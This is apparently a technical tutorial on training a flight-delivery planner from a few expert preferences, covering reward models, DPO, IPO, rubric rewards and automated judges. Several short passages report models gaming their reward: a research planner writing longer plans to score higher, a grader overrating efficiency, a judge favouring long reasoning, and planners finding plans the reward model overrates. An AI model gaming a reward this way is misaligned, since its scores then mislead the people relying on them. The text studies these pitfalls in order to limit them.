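OpenAI used a reward model to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. As *Learning safe behaviour via justified human preferences and hypothetical queries* describes, people first wrote examples of good answers, and engineers trained the language model to imitate those examples. The engineers then fitted a reward model to people's rankings of the language model's answers and used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely.

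The same steps work for plans. However, a reward model fitted to a few hundred judgements will give some strange plans a high score by mistake, and a planner trained only to raise its score may learn to write them. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point. For an order x and a plan y, training maximises the average of

R(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

R is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the planner now writes plan y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability before this training began. β sets the strength of the penalty. The best planner under this objective writes each plan with probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β).

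Recall plans A and B, which the dispatcher scores at −22.5 and −22. If the planner was equally likely to write either one at the start, ideal training would have this effect:

| β | Share of plan B among the two |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 1 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 99% |

At β = 1, the planner writes plan B as often as the dispatcher would choose it. At β = 0.1, it almost always writes plan B, even though the dispatcher only slightly prefers it.

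### Direct preference optimisation

DPO rearranges the formula for the best planner. It expresses the reward as β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a constant that is the same for every plan for that order. The constant cancels when an expert compares two plans, so this expression can replace U in the Bradley-Terry model. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PGPO*, give the resulting loss for plans. For one pair, it is

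loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))).

- x is the planning problem, such as a delivery order.
- y_w is the plan the expert preferred, and y_l is the one the expert rejected.
- π is the planner in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before training.
- β controls how far the planner has to move from the copy to fit the expert's answer.
- σ converts the difference into a probability, as before.

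Suppose the dispatcher prefers plan B to plan A. At the start, the planner writes B with probability 1 in 1,000 and A with probability 2 in 1,000. Real plans have far smaller probabilities, but the loss depends only on how much they change. Because π and π_ref are still identical, both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69.

After some training, the probability of B has doubled to 2 in 1,000 and that of A has halved to 1 in 1,000. With β = 0.5, the expression inside σ is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.69. The planner now implies a 67% chance that the dispatcher prefers B, and the loss is 0.41.

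With β = 0.1, the same change gives only 53% and a loss of 0.63. To reach 67%, B would have to become 1,024 times more likely relative to A, instead of 4 times. If each plan is 500 words long, this only requires making each word of B about 0.7% more likely and each word of A about 0.7% less likely.

The dispatcher answered "B", not "B with 67% probability", so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and the team has to decide when to stop training.

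DPO can also lower the loss by making both plans less likely. If B falls to half its original probability and A to an eighth, the ratio of B's probability to A's is again 4 times its original value, and the loss is the same 0.41. The lost probability goes to other plans, which the dispatcher may never have seen. To prevent this, Cao and colleagues add a second loss, −log π(y_w | x), which trains the planner to imitate the preferred plan.

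### Choosing between the two methods

*Large Language Models* (2026) explains that DPO doesn't need a separate reward model or have to generate new answers during training, so it takes less work. However, a reward model can score plans for orders no dispatcher has judged, and the team can check its predictions against new judgments from dispatchers before using it to train the planner.

Both methods usually need the probability of a plan. For a language model, this is the product of the probabilities of successive words. It is much harder to calculate for diffusion planners, which turn random noise into a path over many small steps, as *Drive As You Like* (2025) points out. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by treating each step as an action with its own probability.

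*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) trains a language-model planner on preferences drawn from task outcomes rather than from experts. The model, which has 14 billion parameters, writes plans for a simplified version of the game Minecraft, and a second neural network tries to carry them out. The researchers run each plan many times and record how often it succeeds. They then pair more successful plans with less successful ones for the same instruction and train the language model on the pairs.

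Before this training, the system completed 11% of the validation tasks. DPO raised this to 21%, and GRPO raised it to 18%. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that rewards plans for scoring above the average of their group. Volovikova and colleagues suggest that DPO did better because the planner only had to rank plans for the same instruction, while reward sizes varied between instructions. The three-point gap could also be due to chance.

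### Training on good plans first

A planner that rarely writes a usable plan learns little from comparisons. Most teams therefore start with supervised training, in which the planner learns to imitate good plans. In Volovikova and colleagues' experiment, the full system completed 35% of single-goal tasks after one cycle and 45% after two, compared with 25% and 13% without supervised training. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* also started DPO from a supervised model.

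In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) used human ratings to measure how much each stage contributed. They started with a neural network that the self-driving car company Waymo had trained on a large set of driving data. Given the last four seconds of a scene, the network proposes 12 paths for the next five seconds. They trained it further on 2,037 difficult scenes and tested it on 479 others.

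People had rated three paths for each scene from 0 to 10. In one version of the training, the network imitated the best-rated path and also learned from the three pairwise comparisons between the rated paths. In another, a general-purpose model chose the best of 12 paths generated by the network, and comparing that path with each of the others gave 11 pairs per scene. In the test, each path received the rating of the human-rated path it matched, minus a deduction if it strayed too far.

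| Further training | Rating-based score | Average distance from the best-rated path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Machine-made pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation only | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation and human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation and machine-made pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Imitation accounted for about three-quarters of the score's improvement from 7.29 to 8.01. Adding the human pairs accounted for the rest and brought the paths closest to the one people rated best. The researchers did not report results for the human pairs without imitation.

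A delivery company can use its old schedules for supervised training, but it should remove the bad ones first. In one case in *Plan-R1* (2025), a human driver broke the speed limit, and so did two planners trained only on demonstrations. A planner also trained with reinforcement learning on coded traffic rules kept to the limit. Plans that dispatchers have corrected are probably better examples than schedules they approved in a hurry.

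### Whole plans, steps and branches

The two plans in a pair can be complete, differ in a single step, or share a beginning and then branch. Cao and colleagues used both complete plans and branches. They trained language models in text-based simulations of household tasks, online shopping and crafting objects in a game. Each model first learned from expert demonstrations. It then attempted each task, and the simulator scored the result. If the demonstration scored higher than the model's attempt, the two formed a pair with the demonstration as the preferred plan.

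For the branches, the researchers gave the model the demonstration's plan and first step and let it choose what to do next. They had it finish the task five times from there and used the average score to judge whether its continuation was better than the demonstrator's. These preferences also come from task outcomes rather than from the experts, who supplied the demonstrations but were not asked to compare plans.

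The table shows average scores out of 100 for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training | Familiar household tasks | New household tasks | Shopping | Crafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 60.0 | 67.2 | 60.2 | 28.0 |
| Full method | 76.4 | 76.9 | 72.2 | 43.0 |
| Without branches | 74.3 | 75.4 | 70.4 | 41.0 |
| Without imitation during DPO | 69.3 | 68.7 | 64.8 | 35.0 |

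Branches added about two points, while continuing to imitate the preferred plans during DPO added seven or eight. The preference-trained models' scores are somewhat inflated because Cao and colleagues reported the best of up to four rounds of training. Part of the gain over supervised training came from writing plans as short pseudocode instead of ordinary sentences.

The results got worse when the researchers also scored individual steps. They found some of the extra pairs ambiguous because it was hard to tell how much an intermediate step had contributed. A dispatcher who sees only part of a schedule would have the same difficulty.

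*DxDirector*, a language model for clinical diagnosis, avoids part of this problem by comparing alternative next steps from the same situation. Branches do this too, and they let the expert see what each choice leads to. They also save time, because the expert reads the shared beginning only once.

When two plans share a beginning, that beginning cancels out of the DPO loss. A plan's probability is the probability of its beginning multiplied by the probability of the rest given that beginning, and the first factor is the same for both plans. Training therefore depends only on the choices after the plans branch.

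### How much the rejected plan should differ

DPO does not identify why the expert preferred a plan. If the preferred plan is punctual, uses a different airfield and has longer explanations, training makes all three features more likely. Irrelevant differences tend to average out over thousands of pairs, but they may not over 145.

One solution is to change only one thing in a good plan. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) does something similar for a model that translates tasks into the planning language PDDL. Software alters a correct PDDL description, then a conventional planner confirms that the altered version is unsolvable or leads to a much worse plan. A delivery company could move one refuelling stop, recalculate the times and ask a dispatcher which version is better.

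Artificial changes to plans can produce mistakes the planner would never make, and it learns little from rejecting those. It may be better to draw most preference pairs from the planner's own plans, pairing plans of similar length that differ in few respects.

### Settings for a few hundred judgements

Teams with little data often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, the correction is the product of two narrow matrices, 4,000 by r and r by 4,000. With a rank r of 8, training adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

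The rank varies widely between projects. *Mortgage Language Model* (2025), which trained on pairs filtered by specialists' ratings, used 8, while Volovikova and colleagues used 64. Since a language model contains many such tables, even at rank 8 there are far more numbers to adjust than answers from three dispatchers. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for training and restricts what can change, but it does not guarantee that the planner learns the right behaviour.

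*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) shows that a small number of preference pairs can change a model's behaviour. It trained a small language model to write more like natural speech, using 89 pairs, a rank of 32 and β = 0.1. On new prompts, the trained model won 18 comparisons with the original, lost 2 and tied 4. However, another language model supplied the training labels and judged the results. The finding also may not carry over to planning, because style appears in every sentence of a text, while a preference about crew rest may affect only one step of a plan.

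**Drift penalty.** Cao and colleagues tried drift penalties (β) of 0.01 and 0.1, Volovikova and colleagues used 0.5, and *DxDirector* gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the usual range. With few, inconsistent answers, it makes sense to start near the top of that range, because a higher β lets the planner fit each answer with a smaller change. Li and colleagues, concerned that they had much less fine-tuning data than original training data, limited drift by having the planner keep imitating its earlier version during reinforcement learning.

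**New pairs.** As the planner changes, the original pairs may no longer resemble the plans it writes. Volovikova and colleagues therefore collected new pairs in each cycle. To check whether this helped, they compared three versions that had the same amount of practice in the game:

| Version | Training tasks with several goals | New combinations of goals |
|---|---|---|
| Planner unchanged | 30% | 11% |
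| Planner unchanged, weaker plans removed | 34% | 10% |
| Planner updated with DPO | 36% | 17% |

Updating the planner made the most difference on new combinations. But with every method Cao and colleagues tested, performance improved in the early rounds and then declined.

Dispatchers can't keep labeling new pairs for as long as the team wants, as a simulator can. In the schedule for the three dispatchers, the team could train the planner on the 25 shared pairs after the first session, then draw some of the 40 new pairs from the updated planner. This allows one update without any extra expert time.

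### Thin evidence from small expert pools

None of the experiments above trained a planner on comparisons from a handful of specialists. The Waymo study comes closest, but it had about 6,100 human pairs, more than 40 times as many as the three dispatchers would provide. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how trained raters produced the ratings, deducting two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. These ratings measure how well a path meets a written standard, not what an individual driver prefers. The description of the rating process does not include the number of raters.

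Results on the same dataset provide some evidence that the choice of reward matters in reinforcement learning. Poutine, a planner that used the rating-based score as its reward, scored 7.99, while AutoVLA, which was rewarded for staying close to the path the car actually drove, scored 7.56. The two planners also used different training data and prompts, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

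In radiotherapy, several recent planners learn from a formula instead of comparisons. *Patient-Specific Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Replanning in Head-and-Neck Cancer Proton Therapy* (2025) uses a 150-point score based on published criteria and a hospital's guidelines. Wang, Feng and Yang (2025) also define the reward in advance in *Automatic Treatment Planning using Reinforcement Learning for High-dose-rate Prostate Brachytherapy*. For *MentalHospital* (2026), clinicians picked the best of five assessments of a psychiatric consultation, but their choices trained a model that evaluates consultations, not one that plans treatment.

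A team with three dispatchers therefore can't look up how many comparisons it needs. It has to treat its first training run as an experiment and keep the original planner in case the new one is worse.

### Leaving the weights alone

With so few judgements, a team should first try putting the preferences in the prompt. The prompt can list the dispatchers' rules, followed by several pairs of plans, each with the preferred plan marked and a short reason for the choice. The dispatchers can read and correct the prompt, and the team can undo a change at once. A prompt also works with commercial models whose weights the company cannot access.

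Published comparisons probably underestimate this approach because they often use older models. Cao and colleagues compared GPT-4, using a method that splits difficult tasks into smaller ones, with a trained model with 8 billion parameters. Both scored 75.0 on familiar household tasks. GPT-4 scored slightly higher on crafting (48.0 against 46.0) but lower on shopping (64.8 against 72.3). Models released since GPT-4 plan much better.

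A planner can also take preferences as an input. *Demo* (2025) describes a radiotherapy model with a slider for each part of the body. Settings that favoured protecting healthy organs over an even dose to the tumour reduced the average dose to the spinal cord by about 11%, compared with the opposite settings. Once the model has been suitably trained, each clinician can choose different settings without retraining it.

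A prompted model may follow a rule in one plan and overlook it in the next, and a long list of examples can be hard to keep consistent. If the planner often writes good plans but doesn't reliably put the best one first, the team can generate ten plans and use a small reward model to select the best. Further training is more worthwhile when none of the ten is good enough, or when generating and ranking them takes too long.

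## Getting more training signal from few judgements

The three dispatchers will provide 225 training judgements, which is very few for a neural planner. If they cannot give more time, the team can try to get more training data from each judgement or take some data from other sources.

### Turning judgements into criteria

When a dispatcher says only that plan B is better than plan A, the team learns about that one pair of plans. If the dispatcher adds that medicines should never wait overnight at an airfield without refrigeration, the team can apply that criterion to every later order for medicines.

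Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected such criteria for medical questions in *ClinAlign*. They began with 7,034 questions that people had asked language models, each with two answers. Three physicians chose the better answer to each question and were unanimous on 55%. GPT-5.1 read the question, both answers and the majority's choice, then drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 checkable items. One physician corrected the draft and another audited the corrections, repeating this until both accepted the rubric. Three-quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round.

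In all, 111 physicians spent 632 hours on this work, or a little over five minutes per example. At that pace, the dispatchers could cover about 130 examples in their twelve hours.

Lyu and colleagues grouped similar rubric items and worked with physicians to condense them into 119 principles. Each principle applies to a certain level of urgency or uncertainty, a certain kind of user or one of 21 types of task. For example, if a patient might be in danger but key details are missing, the answer should explain the risk calmly and list the next steps in order. Given a new question, GPT-5.1 identifies the situation, looks up the matching principles (about 23 per question) and turns them into a rubric. This produced rubrics for another 16,872 questions without physicians writing them.

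The researchers then trained a small language model with GRPO, using another language model to check its answers against the rubrics. The table shows the trained model's scores on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with their own rubrics.

| Rubrics used in training | Training questions | HealthBench, all | HealthBench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6 | 5.2 |
| Machine drafts | 7,034 | 46.9 | 21.2 |
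| Edited by physicians | 7,034 | 51.0 | 22.9 |
| Generated from principles | 7,034 | 51.1 | 24.4 |
| Generated from principles | 23,906 | 52.9 | 27.2 |

The principles worked about as well as rubrics that physicians had edited one by one, and adding more questions improved the results further. In a separate test with a fixed amount of computing, training on many different questions also worked better than repeating a few. A delivery company should therefore apply its dispatchers' criteria to as many different orders as it can.

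The physicians' edits added less than two points on the hard questions. But the machine drafts already contained expert input, because GPT-5.1 was told which answer most of the physicians preferred. Language models also graded the benchmark, and Lyu and colleagues did not ask physicians to compare the final models' answers.

Documents can supply criteria too, which saves even more expert time. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used criteria from published papers to train a language model to write research plans. One language model read each paper and wrote down its research goal and the features a good plan would need. Another cut these features to a ten-item rubric. The planner saw only the goal, and a frozen copy of the same model graded its plans using the rubric.

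For each item, the grader found the relevant part of the plan and checked it against seven general guidelines, such as giving specific details, overlooking no flaws and avoiding wasted effort. The item counted only if that part broke none of them, so a plan that satisfied seven of the ten items scored 0.7. Plans longer than 750 words lost a full point, because early versions of the planner had learned to score higher by writing more.

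Goel and colleagues used their experts only for the final test. For each of 100 machine learning goals, three of the 25 experts compared a plan from the original model with one from the trained model. The experts had 45 minutes for each comparison, or 225 hours in total, and preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time.

| Question | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the stated requirements? | 77% |
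| Which would lead to better research results? | 73% |
| Which is the more thorough investigation? | 73% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 44% |
| Which is more feasible, with fewer unnecessary steps? | 36% |

The trained model's plans were more thorough but also more complicated. The grader was partly responsible, because as training went on it scored the plans higher for efficiency while a stronger language model scored them lower. A delivery planner could similarly learn to add a backup stop for every possible problem. The team can reduce this risk by having code count the stops and flying hours, instead of having a language model judge whether a schedule is efficient.

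The company's operating manual and past incident reports are good sources for a first draft of the rubric. Each dispatcher could then spend ten minutes deleting items that don't matter and adding missing ones. In Goel and colleagues' study, the experts considered 84% of the extracted items at least necessary for a good plan, so the dispatchers may keep most of the draft.

### Training an automated judge

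When judgements are hard to reduce to a list, a team can train a language model to imitate the experts' verdicts, then have it judge thousands of plans.

*MentalHospital* describes five such judges for psychiatric consultations, covering empathy, interviewing, clinical notes, diagnosis and treatment. The researchers had 20 language models play the doctor in 200 simulated cases, three times each. Five other language models then scored the results from 1 to 5 and gave reasons. When enough of them agreed on a score, the researchers trained the judges to imitate their assessments.

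Clinicians saw only the cases on which the five models disagreed, and picked the assessment that best matched the quality of the consultation. The researchers labelled the chosen assessment and any others with the same score as preferred, and the rest as rejected. They then paired each preferred assessment with each rejected one and trained the judges on these pairs with DPO. If two of the five assessments share the chosen score, a single choice gives six pairs (2 × 3).

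To test the judges, three experts scored samples from 40 new cases. The table shows how well the judges matched the experts, averaged over the five subjects.

| Training | Weighted kappa | Same score as the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 36% |
| Imitation of agreed machine assessments | 0.88 | 64% |
| Clinicians' choices added | 0.94 | 79% |

This is a large improvement, but the test included only samples that all three experts had scored the same. It left out the cases on which specialists disagree, which were common in Cagni and colleagues' study of radiotherapy plans. A weighted kappa of 0.94 therefore does not mean that the judges can replace a specialist on a difficult case.

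The judges' ratings of human clinicians are another reason for caution. The human experts scored 83 out of 100 for how well they ranked possible disorders, while the language model QwQ-32B scored 26. Yet the diagnosis judge rated the experts' rigour 2.5 out of 5 and QwQ-32B's 3.1. The researchers interpret such results as evidence that clinicians and language models have complementary strengths. Another possible explanation is that the judge gives higher scores to long written reasoning, which clinicians rarely produce. A judge of flight plans could likewise score a well-explained schedule above a better one with few notes.

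Asking experts only about cases where language models disagree would suit the three dispatchers. The team could give several models the same rubric, accept the labels on which they agree and send the rest to a dispatcher. But the models can all give the same wrong label. If none of them has the information that an airfield closes early on Fridays, they will all approve a plan that lands there on Friday evening, and no dispatcher will see it. The dispatchers therefore also need to check some of the agreed labels.

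### Letting software label what it can check

A program can check whether a plan breaks a coded rule without human input. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, the earlier study of a model that writes PDDL descriptions, got all its preference labels from such programs.

The researchers started with about 1.7 million task descriptions, each with a matching PDDL version. A validator removed those with errors such as undeclared objects, and a conventional planner tried to solve the rest. About 460,000 passed both tests. The researchers used these as the preferred examples and paired them with the damaged versions described earlier. For instance, removing the only road between two depots makes the delivery impossible, though the description still looks correct.

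Before training, the planner could solve only 10% of the well-formed descriptions written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Supervised training on correct descriptions raised this to 80%. The researchers did not report a separate result for the preference pairs, so it is unclear how much those add. For a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, supervised training lowered the rate from 38% to 30%, so even an unlimited supply of correct examples doesn't guarantee that training will help.

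For the delivery company, software can label plans that exceed the legal crew hours or land at a closed airfield. It can also label a pair in which one plan is better on every feature, provided the features cover everything that matters to the dispatchers.

These labels teach the planner to propose fewer unusable schedules, but they cannot show how many flying hours an hour of lateness is worth. When there are few experts, the labels are useful mainly because dispatchers no longer spend time on invalid plans.

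### Starting from related tasks or a language model

A team that has already learned preferences for similar tasks can start from those. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) trained a reward model on ten earlier simulated robot tasks so that it could adapt to a new one from few comparisons. Comparisons about opening windows and drawers, for example, might help it learn to judge how well a robot opens a door.

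Their method looks for starting weights ψ that minimise

sum over earlier tasks i of L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, D_i), D_i).

D_i is the set of comparisons from task i, and L measures how badly the reward model predicts them. The expression ψ − α∇L(ψ, D_i) gives the weights after one training step of size α on that task. The method therefore favours starting weights that become accurate after a single step, even if they are not accurate before it. Each time new answers arrive, the software returns to these starting weights and adapts again using all the answers so far.

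On six new tasks, this approach generally matched an earlier method called PEBBLE with one-twentieth of the comparisons. But PEBBLE needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer, and a twentieth of that is still 1,250. The answers in these tests also came from the simulator's true reward, so they contained no mistakes. By 2026, a delivery company would probably start from a general-purpose language model, but answers from dispatchers at other depots could still be a useful starting point.

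A language model can also suggest a starting point directly. In *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024), a driver describes the route they want in ordinary language. The language model turns this description into likely weights for concepts such as speed, safety and scenery. Comparisons between routes then refine the weights:

P(ω | comparisons, words) ∝ P(comparisons | ω) × P(ω | words).

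Here ω is a set of weights. The first factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model and the second from the language model. MAPLE also uses the language model to predict, from the driver's earlier comments about difficult questions, which of the most informative questions the driver could answer easily. Mahmud and colleagues report that MAPLE sped up learning and made questions easier to answer on two benchmarks, one using real road maps.

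In one version, the language model gives a minimum and maximum for each weight, and every value outside that range gets a probability of zero. This is risky because no number of comparisons can correct a range that excludes the true weight, such as a range of 0.2 to 0.6 for an hour of lateness when the dispatcher's true weight is 1.

A bell curve is safer because it doesn't rule out any weight. Suppose each judgement is a noisy reading of the dispatcher's weight with a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier examples. A starting estimate with a standard deviation of 0.3 then counts for as much as 11 judgements (1 / 0.3²). If that estimate is 0.5 too low, it pulls the result down by 0.26 after 10 real judgements, but by only 0.06 after 75. The starting estimate therefore has the most effect when there are few judgements, whether it helps or harms the result.

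### What ten thousand machine labels contain

Suppose the team trains an automated judge on the three dispatchers' 225 judgements and uses it to label 10,000 pairs. If the planner should reflect the whole profession, the team needs to estimate the average weight that all dispatchers give to lateness. The three dispatchers' answers estimate it with a standard error of 0.19, mostly because dispatchers differ from one another. The judge learned from the same answers, so its 10,000 labels repeat the same error.

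The judge can also add its own errors. If it consistently undervalues lateness by 0.1, the typical error grows to √(0.19² + 0.1²), or about 0.21. More machine labels cannot reduce this error, because the judge makes the same mistake in each one. A large set of machine labels can still help a neural planner apply the dispatchers' preferences to many kinds of orders, but it adds no information about the preferences of dispatchers who were not asked.

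In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how well preferences learned from machine labels carry over to new data. They trained a small "teacher" reward model on the original labels for half of a dataset and had it label the other half. A larger "student" then learned only from the teacher's labels. In one experiment, the student trained on 8,854 machine-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3, a collection of judgements about how helpful language models' answers are. They then tested it on new pairs from HelpSteer3 and on two other helpfulness datasets.

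| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher, original HelpSteer3 labels | 74.0% | 63.9% | 53.0% |
| Large student, teacher's HelpSteer3 labels | 75.7% | 68.7% | 54.4% |
| Large model, original HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |
| Large model, original labels from the dataset tested | 79.3% | 77.3% | 72.6% |

On familiar data, the student did better than its teacher and came close to the model trained on the original labels, but it did little better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful.

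Poor labels explain only part of this failure, since even the original HelpSteer3 labels gave just 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful. Across all of Le and colleagues' transfers between datasets, changing the dataset lowered scores by 5.2 percentage points on average, and using the teacher's labels lowered them by another 1.2. The datasets differ in their questions, in who or what judged the answers, and in the length of the answers. The preferred answers in HelpSteer3 are about seven times as long as those in Anthropic Helpful.

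One possible remedy is to encourage the student to make confident predictions of its own, so that it copies fewer of the teacher's mistakes. When Le and colleagues tried this in the experiment above, accuracy on Anthropic Helpful rose to 61.0%, but on HelpSteer3 the student's accuracy fell to 71.9%, below its teacher's. Averaged over all the transfers, the method made almost no difference.

Their own method keeps the student's internal representations close to those it had before training. It reached 77.6% on HelpSteer3 and 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful, and reduced the average loss from using machine labels to 0.2 points. Scores still dropped when the dataset changed. A delivery company could face a similar problem if it trains a reward model on short European flights and uses it for flights across the Pacific. More machine labels for European flights would not reveal the problem, so dispatchers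 have to judge some Pacific ones.

### Having experts re-judge machine labels

Before training on machine labels, the team should have the dispatchers judge a sample of the same pairs without seeing the labels. A purely random sample would waste much of their time, because many wrong labels don't change which plan the company would fly. For example, the order of the two worst plans out of ten rarely matters.

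To find the machine labels that can affect which plan is chosen, the team can train one reward model on the dispatchers' judgements alone and another on those judgements plus the machine labels. The planner then writes ten plans for each order, and both models score them. If the models give different plans the top score, the machine's label for those two plans goes into a priority group. This group should also include the label for an order's top two plans when their scores are nearly equal.

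Suppose 600 of the 10,000 labels fall into the priority group, and the dispatchers re-judge 60 labels in all:

| Group | Machine labels | Re-judged at random | Dispatchers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to change the chosen plan | 600 | 40 | 10 (25%) |
| Others | 9,400 | 20 | 1 (5%) |

The dispatchers disagreed with 11 of the 60 labels, or 18%, but this overstates the overall rate because the sample favoured difficult cases. Weighting each group by its size gives (600 × 0.25 + 9,400 × 0.05) / 10,000, or about 6%. The 6% alone would also be misleading, because the machine is wrong much more often when its label affects the chosen plan. The 25% disagreement rate in the priority group is based on 40 answers, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 40%.

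Some of this disagreement comes from the dispatchers' mistakes. If they get 10% of answers wrong, they will disagree with even a perfect judge 10% of the time. The team should therefore compare the 25% disagreement rate with the dispatchers' error rate, which it can estimate from pairs they judged more than once. It should also ask for a second opinion on the ten disputed labels.

Each dispatcher re-judges 20 of the 60 labels, which takes 40 minutes at two minutes per label. These re-judgements can replace 20 of the 30 actively chosen pairs in each dispatcher's schedule. This loses little, because the team can also train on the new judgements.

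If the errors have a common cause, the team can correct the rubric and relabel those pairs. For example, if seven of the ten disputed labels involve perishable cargo, the judge may be missing a rule about refrigeration. If the errors have no clear pattern, it is safer to replace the machine labels in the priority group with the dispatchers' answers. The team should then draw a new sample, since the dispatchers' answers to the old one have already influenced the labels.

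## Detecting and limiting overfitting and bias

Suppose the delivery company's trained planner never refuels in Lisbon. This could be a coincidence in the data, if the plans with a Lisbon stop happened to be the later ones in most of the pairs the dispatchers compared. It could be one person's habit, if the dispatcher who judged most of those pairs dislikes Lisbon. Or all three dispatchers may avoid Lisbon because of a strike years ago, although the airfield now runs well. In that case the planner has learned their preferences correctly, but those preferences are out of date.

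Comparing more varied plans can correct a pattern learned from coincidence, and asking more dispatchers can show that a preference is one person's habit. If all the dispatchers share an outdated belief, only evidence from outside the group can reveal it.

### Ten answers that all agree

A dispatcher compares ten pairs of plans. In each pair, the only difference is that one plan arrives an hour earlier, and the dispatcher picks the earlier plan all ten times. If w is the weight of an hour's lateness, the Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a probability of σ(w), and all ten together a probability of σ(w)¹⁰.

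| Weight w | Probability of choosing the punctual plan | Probability of all ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.9995 |

Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, chooses the weight that makes the answers most probable. If a dispatcher picks the punctual plan all ten times, no such weight exists, because a larger one always fits better. The weight grows until the software stops, and the planner will then add almost any number of flying hours to save a few minutes of delay. Ten answers don't justify that, because a dispatcher who picks the punctual plan only 80% of the time would still pick it ten times out of ten in 11% of sessions.

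The standard remedy is a prior, a starting assumption about which weights are plausible. With a standard normal prior (a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1), the software maximises

10 log σ(w) − w²/2.

The maximum is where 10(1 − σ(w)) = w. The left side is the upward pull of the ten answers, which weakens as w grows, and the right side is the prior's pull back towards 0. They balance at w = 1.63, which gives the punctual choice a probability of 0.84. After 100 unanimous answers, the weight would be 3.36 and the probability 0.97, because the prior has less influence as evidence builds up. A wider prior, with a standard deviation of 2, gives a weight of 2.65 and a probability of 0.93 after ten answers.

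The team can't detect an inflated weight from accuracy alone, because the model predicts that the punctual plan will win whether the weight is 1.63 or 10. The team should also calculate the log loss, which is −log of the probability the model gave to the dispatcher's actual answer. If the dispatcher picks the punctual plan 80% of the time, the average loss on new pairs is 0.51 with a weight of 1.63 and 2.0 with a weight of 10.

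Models with many features are also more likely to learn coincidences such as the one about Lisbon. If an irrelevant feature is equally likely to belong to either plan in a pair, the chance that it matches all ten answers, or the opposite of all ten, is 1 in 512. With 1,000 independent features like this, the chance that at least one does is 86%. Unlike a model with three weights, a neural network can pick up thousands of such features.

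### Unanimous labels in DPO

DPO has the same fault, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) explain in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If every label for a pair favours plan B over plan A, only an infinite difference in reward fits the labels perfectly. At any setting of β, that difference outweighs the finite penalty for drifting from the original planner, so the ideal DPO planner never writes plan A.

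Experts' answers can easily be unanimous by chance. If experts prefer plan B 80% of the time, three answers will all favour it in 51% of cases. Most pairs in a small dataset have only one label, which is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model is less prone to overfitting such labels in practice, because engineers restrain its scores during training, which keeps them finite.

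Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the planner a fixed target. Up to a constant factor, the loss for one pair is

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²,

where h = log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)). This is the same gap that DPO widens, but once h reaches 1/(2β), widening it further increases the loss. The table shows the result for two plans that were equally likely at the start, when every label favours plan B.

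| β | Share of plan B, DPO | Share of plan B, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 73% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 5 | 100% | 52% |

The DPO column assumes that training continues until the loss stops falling. Stopping earlier gives a smaller share, but the number of training steps then determines the result as much as β does.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible actions, so they did not show that it produces better plans. IPO also aims for the same gap whether the expert's preference was strong or slight. However, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) still lists DPO as simple but prone to overfitting.

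### Plans that the reward model overrates

A planner that searches for high scores will find the plans that the reward model overrates. Suppose the true quality of its plans has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors are independent and equally large. The highest-scoring of 100 plans will score about 3.5 above average, but only about 1.8 of that will be true quality, and the rest will be error in the plan's favour.

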